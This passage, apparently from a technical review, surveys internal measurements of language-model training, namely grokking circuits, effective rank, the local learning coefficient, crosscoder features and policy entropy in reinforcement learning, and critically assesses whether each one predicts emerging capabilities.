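The general method had been developing for about 8,000 passes before the test loss changed. Once the method was complete, weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised.

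This is about as strong as evidence for an internal signal gets, because Nanda and colleagues knew what the circuit did and could test it by taking it apart. But the evidence comes from hindsight, because computing either measure after 2,000 passes required the key frequencies, which they had found in the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes this as the usual procedure for such measures. Nanda and colleagues also say they could not predict when the sudden improvement would come. The analysis took a lot of manual work for a single task in a tiny network.

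A newer experiment comes closer to providing a signal that works during training. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 31. They chose in advance to watch training updates 4,500 to 12,000. Over those updates, every network kept 100% accuracy on its training pairs and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while its accuracy on other pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

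At several points, the researchers also fitted a new output layer to the network's hidden states, using only the training pairs and leaving the network unchanged. The new layer passed 90% on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The hidden states could therefore support the general solution well before the network's own output layer used them that way. This test required unseen questions with known answers, but no knowledge of the finished circuit.

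But Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an unusual training method. Apart from weight decay, each update moves the weights by a fixed distance, no matter how small the gradient is. This makes it easier for a network to keep changing while its loss is flat, so delays of this length may be less common in ordinary training.

### Counting the directions in use

Nobody knows the circuits behind most of a language model's skills, so researchers have looked for signals that don't require knowing them. The best known is effective rank. Each of a model's hidden states is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Effective rank measures how many directions these points spread out in, so it is close to one when they all lie near a single line and ten when they spread evenly in ten directions.

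Researchers collect the hidden states for a set of texts in a matrix and compute its singular values, $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which measure how strongly the points spread along each independent direction. They turn these into shares and take the exponential of the entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

If the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, their shares of the total are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 1.21, and the effective rank is about 3.4. Four equal singular values would give an effective rank of exactly 4.

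Some researchers use the squares of the singular values instead, which are the eigenvalues of a related matrix. Here the squares are 16, 4, 1 and 1, so the largest direction has 73% of the total instead of 50%, and the effective rank drops to about 2.3. The hidden states are the same in both cases, so effective ranks from different papers can be compared only if the papers used the same convention. The version with unsquared singular values is called RankMe.

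### A collapse before hard tasks

The most direct test of effective rank as an early signal is *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026). Billa trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks at once, each with three levels of difficulty: copying, reversing, comparing, parity, sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Billa counted a task as learned at the first of three checkpoints in a row with at least 50% accuracy. By that rule, the models learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and model.

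The table shows the training step at which three of the models learned some of the tasks at the middle level.

| Task | 405,000 weights | 25 million weights | 151 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two-digit numbers | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Copying five digits | 700 | 600 | 400 |
| Sorting five digits | 1,100 | 700 | 500 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 5,700 | 3,200 | 2,600 |
| Modular arithmetic | 6,500 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
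| Multiplying one digit by two | 6,900 | 4,100 | 3,400 |

Billa calls the last three tasks hard and the others easy. For each task, Billa measured the effective rank of the final layer's hidden states on 200 examples. The rank dropped sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered, for every task and model. The drop was deepest in the layers closest to the output. In a four-layer model working on modular arithmetic, the first layer had an effective rank of 8.2 at the low point, while the last had 1.7.

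For modular arithmetic, the low point was close to 2 in models of all sizes. Billa connects this with the clock method, which places numbers on a circle and so needs two dimensions. The match could be a coincidence, though, because the models reached the low point thousands of steps before they learned the harder forms of the task.

Billa calls a signal a precursor if its characteristic change comes before the model learns the task. Billa compared five measures in the smallest model, on the eight combinations of hard task and level that the model eventually learned.

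| Measure | What it describes | Change came first | Quality of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of hidden states | Number of directions in use | 8 of 8 | Clear drop and recovery |
| Largest curvature | How sharply the loss bends in its steepest direction | 8 of 8 | Swings widely between checkpoints |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of gradients across batches | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
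| Gradient effective rank | Variety of gradients across single examples | 3 of 8 | Usually too late |
| Local learning coefficient | Complexity of the current solution | No distinct event | No sudden change to detect |

Effective rank was also among the fastest measures to compute, at about one second per checkpoint. Billa computed it from singular values but the gradient's effective rank from eigenvalues, so even these two measures are on different scales.

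Billa then looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open language models. Most of the benchmarks were too easy to show a delay, but logical deduction, in which the model has to put things in order from a set of clues, was hard enough. Pythia-2.8B, with 2.8 billion weights, got none of these problems right through step 10,000. Its accuracy reached 24% at step 50,000 and 50% when training ended at step 143,000. The effective rank of its hidden states on these problems had reached its low point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps between the internal change and the skill.

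### Does the collapse predict anything?

The collapse does come first, but we can learn little from that order. It happens near the start of every run, so it almost inevitably comes before any task that a model learns late. In Billa's models, the learning rate rises during a warm-up that ends at step 1,000. All six models learned the three hard tasks after step 2,500 at the middle level, so the end of the warm-up would also count as a perfect precursor, even though the developer sets that step in advance and it carries no information about what the model has learned.

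Billa's robustness checks don't deal with this problem, because any event early enough in training would pass them. The collapse still came first in all 54 cases when Billa repeated the training from three random starting points, and for accuracy thresholds from 30% to 70%. The few exceptions are consistent with this. When Billa counted all three levels of the hard tasks, the collapse came first in eight of nine cases (89%) in two of the larger models. Those models learned to multiply single digits by steps 500 and 900, so the exception is probably a task they learned before the collapse ended.

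The size of the gap on Pythia-2.8B also depends on arbitrary choices. It is 49,000 steps when measured from the recovery at step 1,000 to the checkpoint at step 50,000, when the model could solve 24% of the problems. Under the 50% rule that Billa used for the small models, it would be about 142,000 steps. A developer can't tell from a signal this early whether the skill will appear soon or at the end of the run.

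The collapse also doesn't show whether the skill will appear at all. Pythia-410M went through the same collapse on the logical deduction problems, with a low point of 6.8 compared with 7.8 in the larger model, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Billa's smallest model went through the collapse on multiplication but never learned to multiply two-digit numbers. The precursor rate includes only tasks that a model learned, so it leaves out false alarms, in which the collapse occurs but the skill never appears.

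A useful signal would at least show which of two tasks a model will learn first. Billa tested whether the effective rank early in training does this. It gave the right order 93% of the time when one task was easy and the other hard, but did no better than chance when both were easy or both were hard. Most developers could predict the order of an easy and a hard task, such as copying digits and multiplying them, without looking inside the model.

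The collapse may be part of a general reorganisation at the start of training. In Pythia it occurred on all seven standard benchmarks, including one made of ordinary text, and *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that two other internal measures jump between steps 256 and 512 in Pythia-1.4B. To test whether the collapse helps a model learn, Billa froze one layer of the smallest model during the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the output layer delayed learning of the hardest addition task by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. In a repeat with another random start, freezing either layer delayed it. Billa concludes that the experiment provides no reliable evidence about cause.

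The log-probability of the right answers is a simpler signal that often came earlier than the collapse. Billa recorded it as a continuous measure of progress, and it reached the midpoint between its first and last values 3 to 15 times sooner than accuracy reached 50%. If that midpoint counts as learning the task, the collapse came first in only 22% to 33% of the hard cases in three of the larger models. Billa objects that accuracy at the midpoint was usually below 15%, so the model couldn't yet do the task. That is a good reason not to call the task learned, but a developer who wants a warning could still watch the log-probability.

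### Reading answers the model cannot give

Billa has better evidence that the hidden states contain useful information before the model's answers improve. At each checkpoint, Billa trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the next character of the right answer from the model's hidden states. At the last checkpoint before the smallest model learned to sort five digits, the model got 34% of the answers right, while the probe got 98% of the characters right. For copying, the figures were 0% and 81%.

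The two percentages measure different things, because the model has to get a whole answer right and the probe only one character. If the probe's errors were independent, its 98% per character on sorting would mean about 90% of five-digit answers correct, so the gap there is too large for this to explain. On addition, its 75% per character would mean 56% of two-digit answers and 42% of three-digit ones. The model was already at 43%, so the gap disappears.

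On other tasks, a high probe score may not be evidence that the model has learned anything. The answer to a parity problem is the word "odd" or "even", spelled out letter by letter. If the probe can use the earlier letters, as this kind of test normally allows, only the first letter is hard. Guessing that letter at random and filling in the rest would get about 86% of the letters right, and Billa's probe scored 87% on the smallest model. Billa also notes that probes do well on some tasks, such as comparing numbers, even when the model's weights are still random. The probe then learns the task from the structure of the input, not from anything the model has learned.

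The comparison is also little help in determining how early the information appeared. The smallest model learned most of these tasks within the first 10,000 steps, while Billa was saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, so the last checkpoint before learning usually came only about 100 steps earlier. Measuring how far the probe leads the model would require comparing the steps at which each reaches the same accuracy on whole answers, and subtracting the accuracy a probe achieves on an untrained model.

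### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient is another signal that works without knowledge of the circuit. It describes how complex a model's current solution is, and it comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many different settings of the weights give the same behaviour. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain it in terms of how much room there is around the current weights before the loss gets noticeably worse.

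Suppose the weights are at a low point of the loss. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε gets small, this volume usually shrinks in proportion to a power of it:

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

(Some cases have an additional logarithmic factor.) The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues give two examples with two weights. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, it rises in every direction from its minimum and λ is 1, so halving the permitted rise in loss halves the area. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$, either weight can change without raising the loss while the other is zero, and λ is 1/4. Halving the permitted rise then shrinks the area by only 16%.

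A low coefficient λ means that many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same, so specifying the solution takes less precision. For an ordinary statistical model whose parameters all matter, λ is half the number of parameters. For neural networks it is usually much lower.

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. They start from the checkpoint's weights, $w^*$, and take many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss, a pull back towards $w^*$ and some random noise. They average the loss over the points they visit and compare it with the loss at the start:

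$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{n}{\ln n}\left(\overline{L} - L(w^*)\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples and $\overline{L}$ is the average loss during the walk. With a million examples, a rise in loss from 2.000 to 2.001 gives an estimate of 72. If the solution is simple in this sense, the noise raises the loss only slightly and the estimate is low. The estimate also depends on settings such as the strength of the pull, so a developer has to keep these the same for all checkpoints. Another limitation is that the theory defines the coefficient only at a low point of the loss, which a model in the middle of training hasn't reached.

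The estimate can still reveal differences between runs that training loss does not. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum, a setting that carries part of each update into the next. Most runs ended with a training loss near zero, but those with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimated coefficients and did better on test images. This is evidence that the coefficient can indicate which of several runs generalises best, but a developer following a single run needs to know whether it changes before the model's abilities do.

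### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient through the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided the run into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

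| Training steps | What the model learned or built |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text |

The last two rows describe parts of a single circuit. If a text mentions Ada Quill and "Ada" appears again later, the first kind of head has already marked "Quill" as the word that came after "Ada". The second kind uses that mark to find "Quill" and make it more probable as the next word. In a fifth stage, Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

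Unlike restricted loss, the coefficient required no prior knowledge of the circuit, so it is useful for finding periods of training that deserve a closer look. But Hoogland and colleagues report only that the stages coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, and don't claim that the stages precede or cause those changes. They also found the stage boundaries by smoothing the curve after training. During a run, a developer can recognise a brief plateau only once the curve has started to move again.

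The attention heads that later formed the induction circuit began passing information to each other in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any sign of the circuit. The coefficient didn't reveal this early change. Hoogland and colleagues found it by measuring the connections between heads they already knew would end up in the circuit, so they relied on hindsight, as in the modular addition work.

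A rise or fall in the coefficient also does not show whether a model is getting better. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small transformer to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. Its coefficient fell steeply during two late stages, while the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

### Ahead of behaviour or alongside it

Using the coefficient as a warning signal seems promising in grokking, because the network moves from a complex memorised solution to a simpler general one while its training loss stays near zero. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked the coefficient in small networks learning modular addition, averaging over 100 runs. Its curve closely resembled that of the loss on unseen examples, even though they computed it from training examples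 alone. This could help a developer who has no clean test data, but anyone who has such data would learn about the same thing from an ordinary test.

The coefficient peaked before the networks began to generalise, then fell as accuracy on unseen examples climbed. A peak is hard to identify until the coefficient has started to fall, and Cullen and colleagues don't test whether it could be used to predict generalisation. In their account, the coefficient shows which solution is preferable in the long run, while the details of the training process determine when a network switches to it.

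Billa also found no distinct change in the coefficient before a task was learned, but this result is less clear because Billa gives two descriptions that can't both fit the same curve. The text describes a peak near step 400 followed by a continuous decline, while a caption about modular arithmetic in the same model describes a coefficient that rises with accuracy. Both descriptions are evidence against a sudden warning before the skill appears.

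In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether the theory could explain how long grokking takes. The idea came from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends on energy. Lakkapragada combined each network's loss and coefficient into a quantity called free energy and compared its change with the time the network took to move from memorising to generalising. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked. The relation had the expected direction but was weak. In a second, inconclusive test on 60 networks with a different task, the direction depended on how Lakkapragada identified the sudden changes. The calculation uses the coefficient from after the network has grokked, so even a strong relation couldn't have been used as a forecast in this form.

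## Internal measurements on language model checkpoints and in laboratory training runs

In Billa's analysis of Pythia, effective rank collapsed and recovered within the first thousand steps of pretraining. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked effective rank over whole runs in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* and found that it rises and falls again long after that point, while the loss falls almost steadily. If models gained new abilities at those later turns, effective rank would give developers information that the loss curve does not.

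### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues studied Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and collected the last layer's hidden state at the end of each passage. They computed effective rank from the squared singular values of these hidden states, which are proportional to the variance along each direction. They also use the name RankMe for this version.

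They also measured how quickly the variance shrinks from the largest direction to the smallest. In language models, it roughly follows a power law:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the *i*-th largest direction and α is the spectral decay exponent. The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first if α is 1, and a hundredth if α is 2. A larger exponent therefore means that more of the variance lies in the first few directions. With only four directions, raising α from 1 to 2 lowers the effective rank from about 3.5 to 2.4. Both measures are computed from the same variances, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation of either.

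The models went through three phases:

| Phase | Effective rank | What happened at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse ("warmup") | Drops quickly | The learning rate rose to its full value, and the models wrote repetitive text |
| Expansion ("entropy-seeking") | Grows two- to threefold | Predictions moved closer to the frequencies of short phrases in the training data |
| Compression ("compression-seeking") | Falls again | Accuracy on factual questions rose sharply |

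The pattern also appeared in the middle layers and with other texts. Late in training, the larger OLMo 2 model showed signs of another expansion and compression, so there may be more than three phases.

### Memorised phrases and factual questions

Li and colleagues measured how closely a model follows short phrases from its training data by comparing it with an ∞-gram model, a much simpler predictor. The ∞-gram model searches the training data for the tokens that precede the one being predicted. If the full sequence never occurs there, it drops the earliest token and searches again until it finds a match, then counts which tokens came next. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the match was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases.

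They then calculated the rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the answers. In Pythia models with at least a billion weights, this correlation rose during expansion and peaked near its end. During compression it levelled off or fell slightly.

Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low for longer and then rose suddenly, mostly during compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models first learn short phrases and later learn to use longer stretches of text.

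The TriviaQA result only weakly supports that conclusion, because a model can get better at factual questions by learning more facts, without getting better at using long texts. The sudden rise could also come partly from all-or-nothing scoring.

Compression alone isn't evidence that a model has learned to understand long texts. Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a tiny linear model that only sorted inputs into classes. This required only that some classes be more common than others and that there be fewer dimensions than classes. The model separated the common classes first, then expanded, and finally fitted the rare classes into directions it was already using. When the researchers removed either condition, the compression disappeared. These conditions plausibly explain why language models compress too, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is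 larger than the number of dimensions.

### Removing the leading directions

Li and colleagues also tested which directions the models depend on. They removed the 10 or 50 highest-variance directions from the hidden states, or kept only those, and measured accuracy on SciQ. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the six models.

| Model | All directions | Without top 10 | Without top 50 | Only top 10 | Only top 50 |
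|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 | 22.5 | 31.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 20.2 | 32.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 97.0 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 15.5 | 30.8 |

When the models used only the 10 leading directions, they did about as well on SciQ as guessing, which gets about 25% right because each question has four options. Removing those 10 directions made little difference to the models' accuracy. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to measure the whole spectrum instead of a few leading directions.

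The result also makes effective rank harder to interpret, because the leading directions strongly influence it but barely affect SciQ accuracy. These directions have the largest shares of the variance, so a change in their shares could move effective rank a lot while SciQ accuracy barely changes.

### What the coincidence can show

Across each model's checkpoints, higher SciQ accuracy was associated with lower effective rank. The correlations ranged from −0.62 to −0.89 in five Pythia models and the smaller OLMo 2 model. Li and colleagues report very small p-values, but neighbouring checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations.

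The direction of the correlation between rank and accuracy also depends on which checkpoints are included. SciQ accuracy rose during both expansion and compression, so during expansion alone, higher rank went with higher accuracy. Anything else that changes steadily during training, such as the number of steps, would also correlate with accuracy. Li and colleagues had one training run for each model, so they can show that the phases coincide with gains, but not that a model that compressed earlier or more strongly would have gained more. They describe their findings as mainly correlational.

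Other researchers have since seen similar phases in new training runs. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained Pythia models on the same texts in several different orders, for example with simpler vocabulary first. They computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five phases. Whatever the order of the texts, the models went through the same phases, though they spent different amounts of time in each. For the two smallest model sizes, they repeated the runs from three random starting points. Because these phases are so general, they are easy to reproduce but reveal little about which particular skills a model has learned.

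*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) compares four models at the same point in training. Each has 254 million weights and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text. One started from random weights, and the other three were first trained on logical derivations, bracket languages or simple algorithms. In all four, effective rank rose and later fell.

The models that had been trained on logic and on brackets finished with the same perplexity, 11.07, but the logic model solved 87.4% of a set of elementary language tasks, compared with 80.3% for the bracket model. The logic model's hidden states also had the lowest effective rank of the four models' during compression.

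This is more informative than a correlation over time, but there was only one full run per model. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with prior practice had reached 80%, which favours those models over the one without it. The logic practice could also have lowered the rank and improved the skills separately.

Comparisons between models with different training settings are less encouraging. For *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the last hidden state into scores for the next token. Larger batches raised this rank without reliably improving the models. The geometry of the last layer's hidden states changed little between settings and did not explain differences in performance.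 Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing such measures only between models with matching training settings.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning stages

Li and colleagues also tracked effective rank through the post-training of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and kept rising during a second stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. It then fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

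The fall came with a loss of variety. With 16 attempts per problem, the model solved more problems from the AMC 2023 mathematics competition after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning than before, but with 256 attempts it solved fewer. Training had made some right answers easier to get and others harder to find. A developer who measured only success with few attempts would have missed that some answers had become harder to find.

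Tülu went through the three stages in a fixed order and with different data in each, so the contrast in effective rank may not come from the training method alone. It is also unclear whether a developer should want effective rank to rise or fall. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the smaller OLMo 2 model, they treated a higher effective rank as a sign that the base model had improved. But in their pretraining analysis of the same model, higher SciQ accuracy went with a lower effective rank.

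### Following single features

Effective rank reduces all the hidden states to one number, which can't show what a model has learned. Researchers therefore also track features, which are directions in the hidden states that respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. They usually find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state by adding up a few directions from a long list. They label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

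Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of the same model with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, only 30% of the features matched. If each checkpoint has its own autoencoder, a feature that seems to appear between two checkpoints may therefore result from the autoencoders' starting weights rather than a change in the model.

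Using one autoencoder for every checkpoint doesn't solve the problem either. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an autoencoder trained on the output weights of the finished Pythia-160M failed to reconstruct the output weights of early checkpoints.

A crosscoder avoids separate lists by learning one list for many checkpoints at once. For a text *x*, it combines the hidden states $h_c(x)$ from every checkpoint *c* into a single set of feature activations, and then rebuilds each checkpoint's hidden state from that set:

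$$f(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_c E_c\,h_c(x) + b\right), \qquad \hat{h}_c(x) = D_c\,f(x) + b_c$$

The encoder weights $E_c$ and decoder weights $D_c$ differ between checkpoints, *b* and $b_c$ are constants, and σ sets most activations to zero. Feature 500, for example, is the same feature at every checkpoint, but its direction, a column of $D_c$, can change. A penalty during the crosscoder's training pushes the length of this direction towards zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't useful. Plotting the length against the language model's training time shows when the feature formed.

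### What appeared when

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B.

| Pythia training steps | What they saw |
|---|---|
| 0 | Features for particular tokens, already present in the random weights |
| Up to about 1,000 | The model learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, but few new features formed |
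| About 1,000 | Most of the lasting features began to form, and existing ones changed direction sharply |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | Features that respond to the previous token |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Most induction features, which continue earlier patterns, and features that depend on wider context |

Hoogland and colleagues found the same order in their much smaller model. More complex features also tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

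They also checked whether the features affect the model's answers. One task was to choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Several of these features were the largest contributor to the right answer at different points in training. In this and two other simple tasks, removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen largely preserved it.

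Removing features gives better evidence than a matching curve because it shows that the model uses them. But Ge and colleagues chose the features by their average contribution over all the checkpoints, including later ones, so a developer in the middle of a run couldn't have chosen them this way.

### Features that change while accuracy stays flat

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied the internals of models whose benchmark scores had stopped rising. They trained crosscoders on groups of two or three checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights each. Pythia's accuracy on English subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level until training ended.

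For every feature, they estimated how much removing it would change the model's preference for the right verb. They called this the feature's indirect effect, or IE, and calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{k}|\text{IE}_k|}$$

For example, a feature for prepositions had a share of 0% at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 99% at 286 billion, so it began to matter only after accuracy had levelled off. Early features often responded to particular word endings, while later ones responded to whole grammatical categories. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, accuracy was similar at 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, but several languages shared many more of their most important features at the later checkpoint.

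Bayazit and colleagues' results show that a model can keep changing in ways that affect its answers while its score stays flat. But the model may have only replaced one good way of choosing verbs with another, without getting better at grammar, in which case the flat score was accurate. They would have to test the same checkpoints on harder sentences to see whether the new features helped there. They also acknowledge that labelling features is partly subjective and that their method only approximates the effect of removing a feature.

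### Matching features by when they activate

Researchers can also train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) did this at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They recorded how strongly each feature responded to the same 20,000 tokens, then paired features from neighbouring checkpoints to maximise the total correlation between their responses. If a pair's correlation was below 0.5, they counted the earlier feature as having died and the later one as newly born.

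New features appeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. About 50 features in each model, which Stecher and colleagues call carriers, lasted through most of the run. In the smaller model, 73% of the carriers were present by step 1,000, when the loss was still above 5. The loss was about 2.9 at the end of the run.

Removing all the carriers at once raised the smaller model's loss by 0.90. Removing a similar number of equally broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57, and the confidence intervals overlap. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where the loss rose by 0.52 and 0.14, respectively.

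The finding that carriers form early follows partly from the definition. To count as a carrier, a feature had to be stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start, so it had to exist by step 40,000 out of 143,000. The definition doesn't explain why so many carriers existed by step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues could also use a feature's activity at that step to predict fairly well whether it would become a carrier. Given one future carrier and one other feature, their predictor ranked the future carrier higher about four times in five. The predictor only forecasts how long a feature will last, so it doesn't show what the model will be able to do.

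*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies a fixed autoencoder to a model during reinforcement learning. The overlap between the features active before training and those active later fell smoothly from 100% to 71.6%, with the largest changes close to the output. A fixed autoencoder is less of a problem here than in pretraining because the model is already trained when reinforcement learning begins. But it left about 52% of the variance unexplained before reinforcement learning began, and it can't add features for anything new.

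### Policy entropy in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own widely used internal signal, policy entropy. "Policy" is the field's term for the model's way of choosing its next action, which for a language model is the next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

The entropy is 0 if the model gives one possible next token 100% probability, 0.33 if it gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and 0.69 if it gives them 50% each. *No Free Lunch* (2025) defines policy entropy as the average of this entropy over all the tokens in the model's answers. Computing it requires the model's probabilities but not the correct answers.

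In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues studied eleven open models from four families, using three training algorithms, and found that entropy fell steeply early in training while scores rose. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in score.

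Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between entropy *H* and benchmark score *R* with

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The term $e^H$ is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. It can't fall below 1, which it reaches when entropy is zero, so the highest possible score is *b* − *a*. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8. The model then scores 44% at an entropy of 0.6, 53% at 0.3, and a maximum of 60% at zero. If *a* and *b* stay constant during a run, a developer could estimate them from early checkpoints and calculate where the score will level off.

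Their explanation is that training usually rewards tokens the model already considers likely. In their account, making those tokens even more likely raises the score but lowers the model's entropy. This leaves less probability for the alternatives, so the model tries fewer new approaches and has less to learn from.

To test whether this could be slowed, Cui and colleagues limited the training updates from the tokens that reduce entropy most. According to *Recipe*, a guide from the open-source reinforcement learning library verl, their methods beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0 points in a 7-billion-weight model and 6.4 points in a 32-billion-weight one. The larger model gained 15.0 points on AIME 2024 and 14.6 on AIME 2025. Both sets are small, but the similar gain on the newer one makes leaked questions a less likely explanation. The results support controlling entropy, but the methods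 also changed which tokens the model learned from, so entropy may not account for the whole gain.

### Same entropy, different scores

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) disputes the use of entropy to predict performance. Two runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 had nearly the same entropy at each step, but the run with larger batches scored much higher throughout. It isn't surprising that this run had learned more, since it had processed 2.7 times as many attempts by any given step, but entropy didn't reflect the extra learning.

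Both runs could still fit Cui and colleagues' formula with different values of *a* and *b*. But then a developer would have to estimate those values again whenever the batch size changed, and couldn't tell from entropy alone which of two runs was better.

Entropy also depends on training choices that have little to do with ability. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three: the clipping limits on each update, the use of attempts generated by an older version of the model, and the variety of the training data. It also finds that models whose entropy falls furthest become less calibrated, meaning their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

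Too much entropy can also hinder learning. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes runs in which entropy rises so far that random variation obscures what the model could learn from its rewards. Loosening the upper clipping limit kept entropy from collapsing, but performance still stalled later.

A more basic limitation is that the formula predicts a benchmark score rather than capability, so if test questions have leaked, the predicted ceiling applies to the inflated score. Falling entropy shows that a model is becoming more confident in its answers, which would happen whether it was learning to solve problems or becoming more likely to recite memorised solutions.

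### What developers do with these measurements

Of the signals in this section, entropy has the clearest practical use during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers to record it from the first step. In the guide's example, the entropy of a search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring. A developer who sees this can change the training settings before wasting more computing time. This decision depends on whether training is still working, so entropy doesn't need to measure the model's capability to be useful here.

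Large companies also measure their own models internally. OpenAI, for example, measures loss and uses activation detectors to look for misconduct. But when it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and when it paused reinforcement learning later that month, it didn't cite effective rank, features or entropy as evidence of what the model could do.

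## Predicting test scores from hidden states

Effective rank and entropy have no fixed relation to the number of problems a model can solve. Liu and colleagues instead train a small network to predict a model's test score from its hidden states. This lets a developer skip the slowest part of a test, which is generating the answers token by token.

### How the predictor works

The developer runs a full test on one checkpoint. The model answers each question eight times, and the share of correct answers becomes that question's label. The developer then trains the predictor to estimate this label from the model's hidden states as it reads the question. At later checkpoints, the model only has to read the test questions. The predictor estimates the chance of success on each one, and the average of these estimates is the predicted score. This predictor estimates only whether the answer will be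 right, whereas Billa's probes extract parts of the answer from the hidden states.

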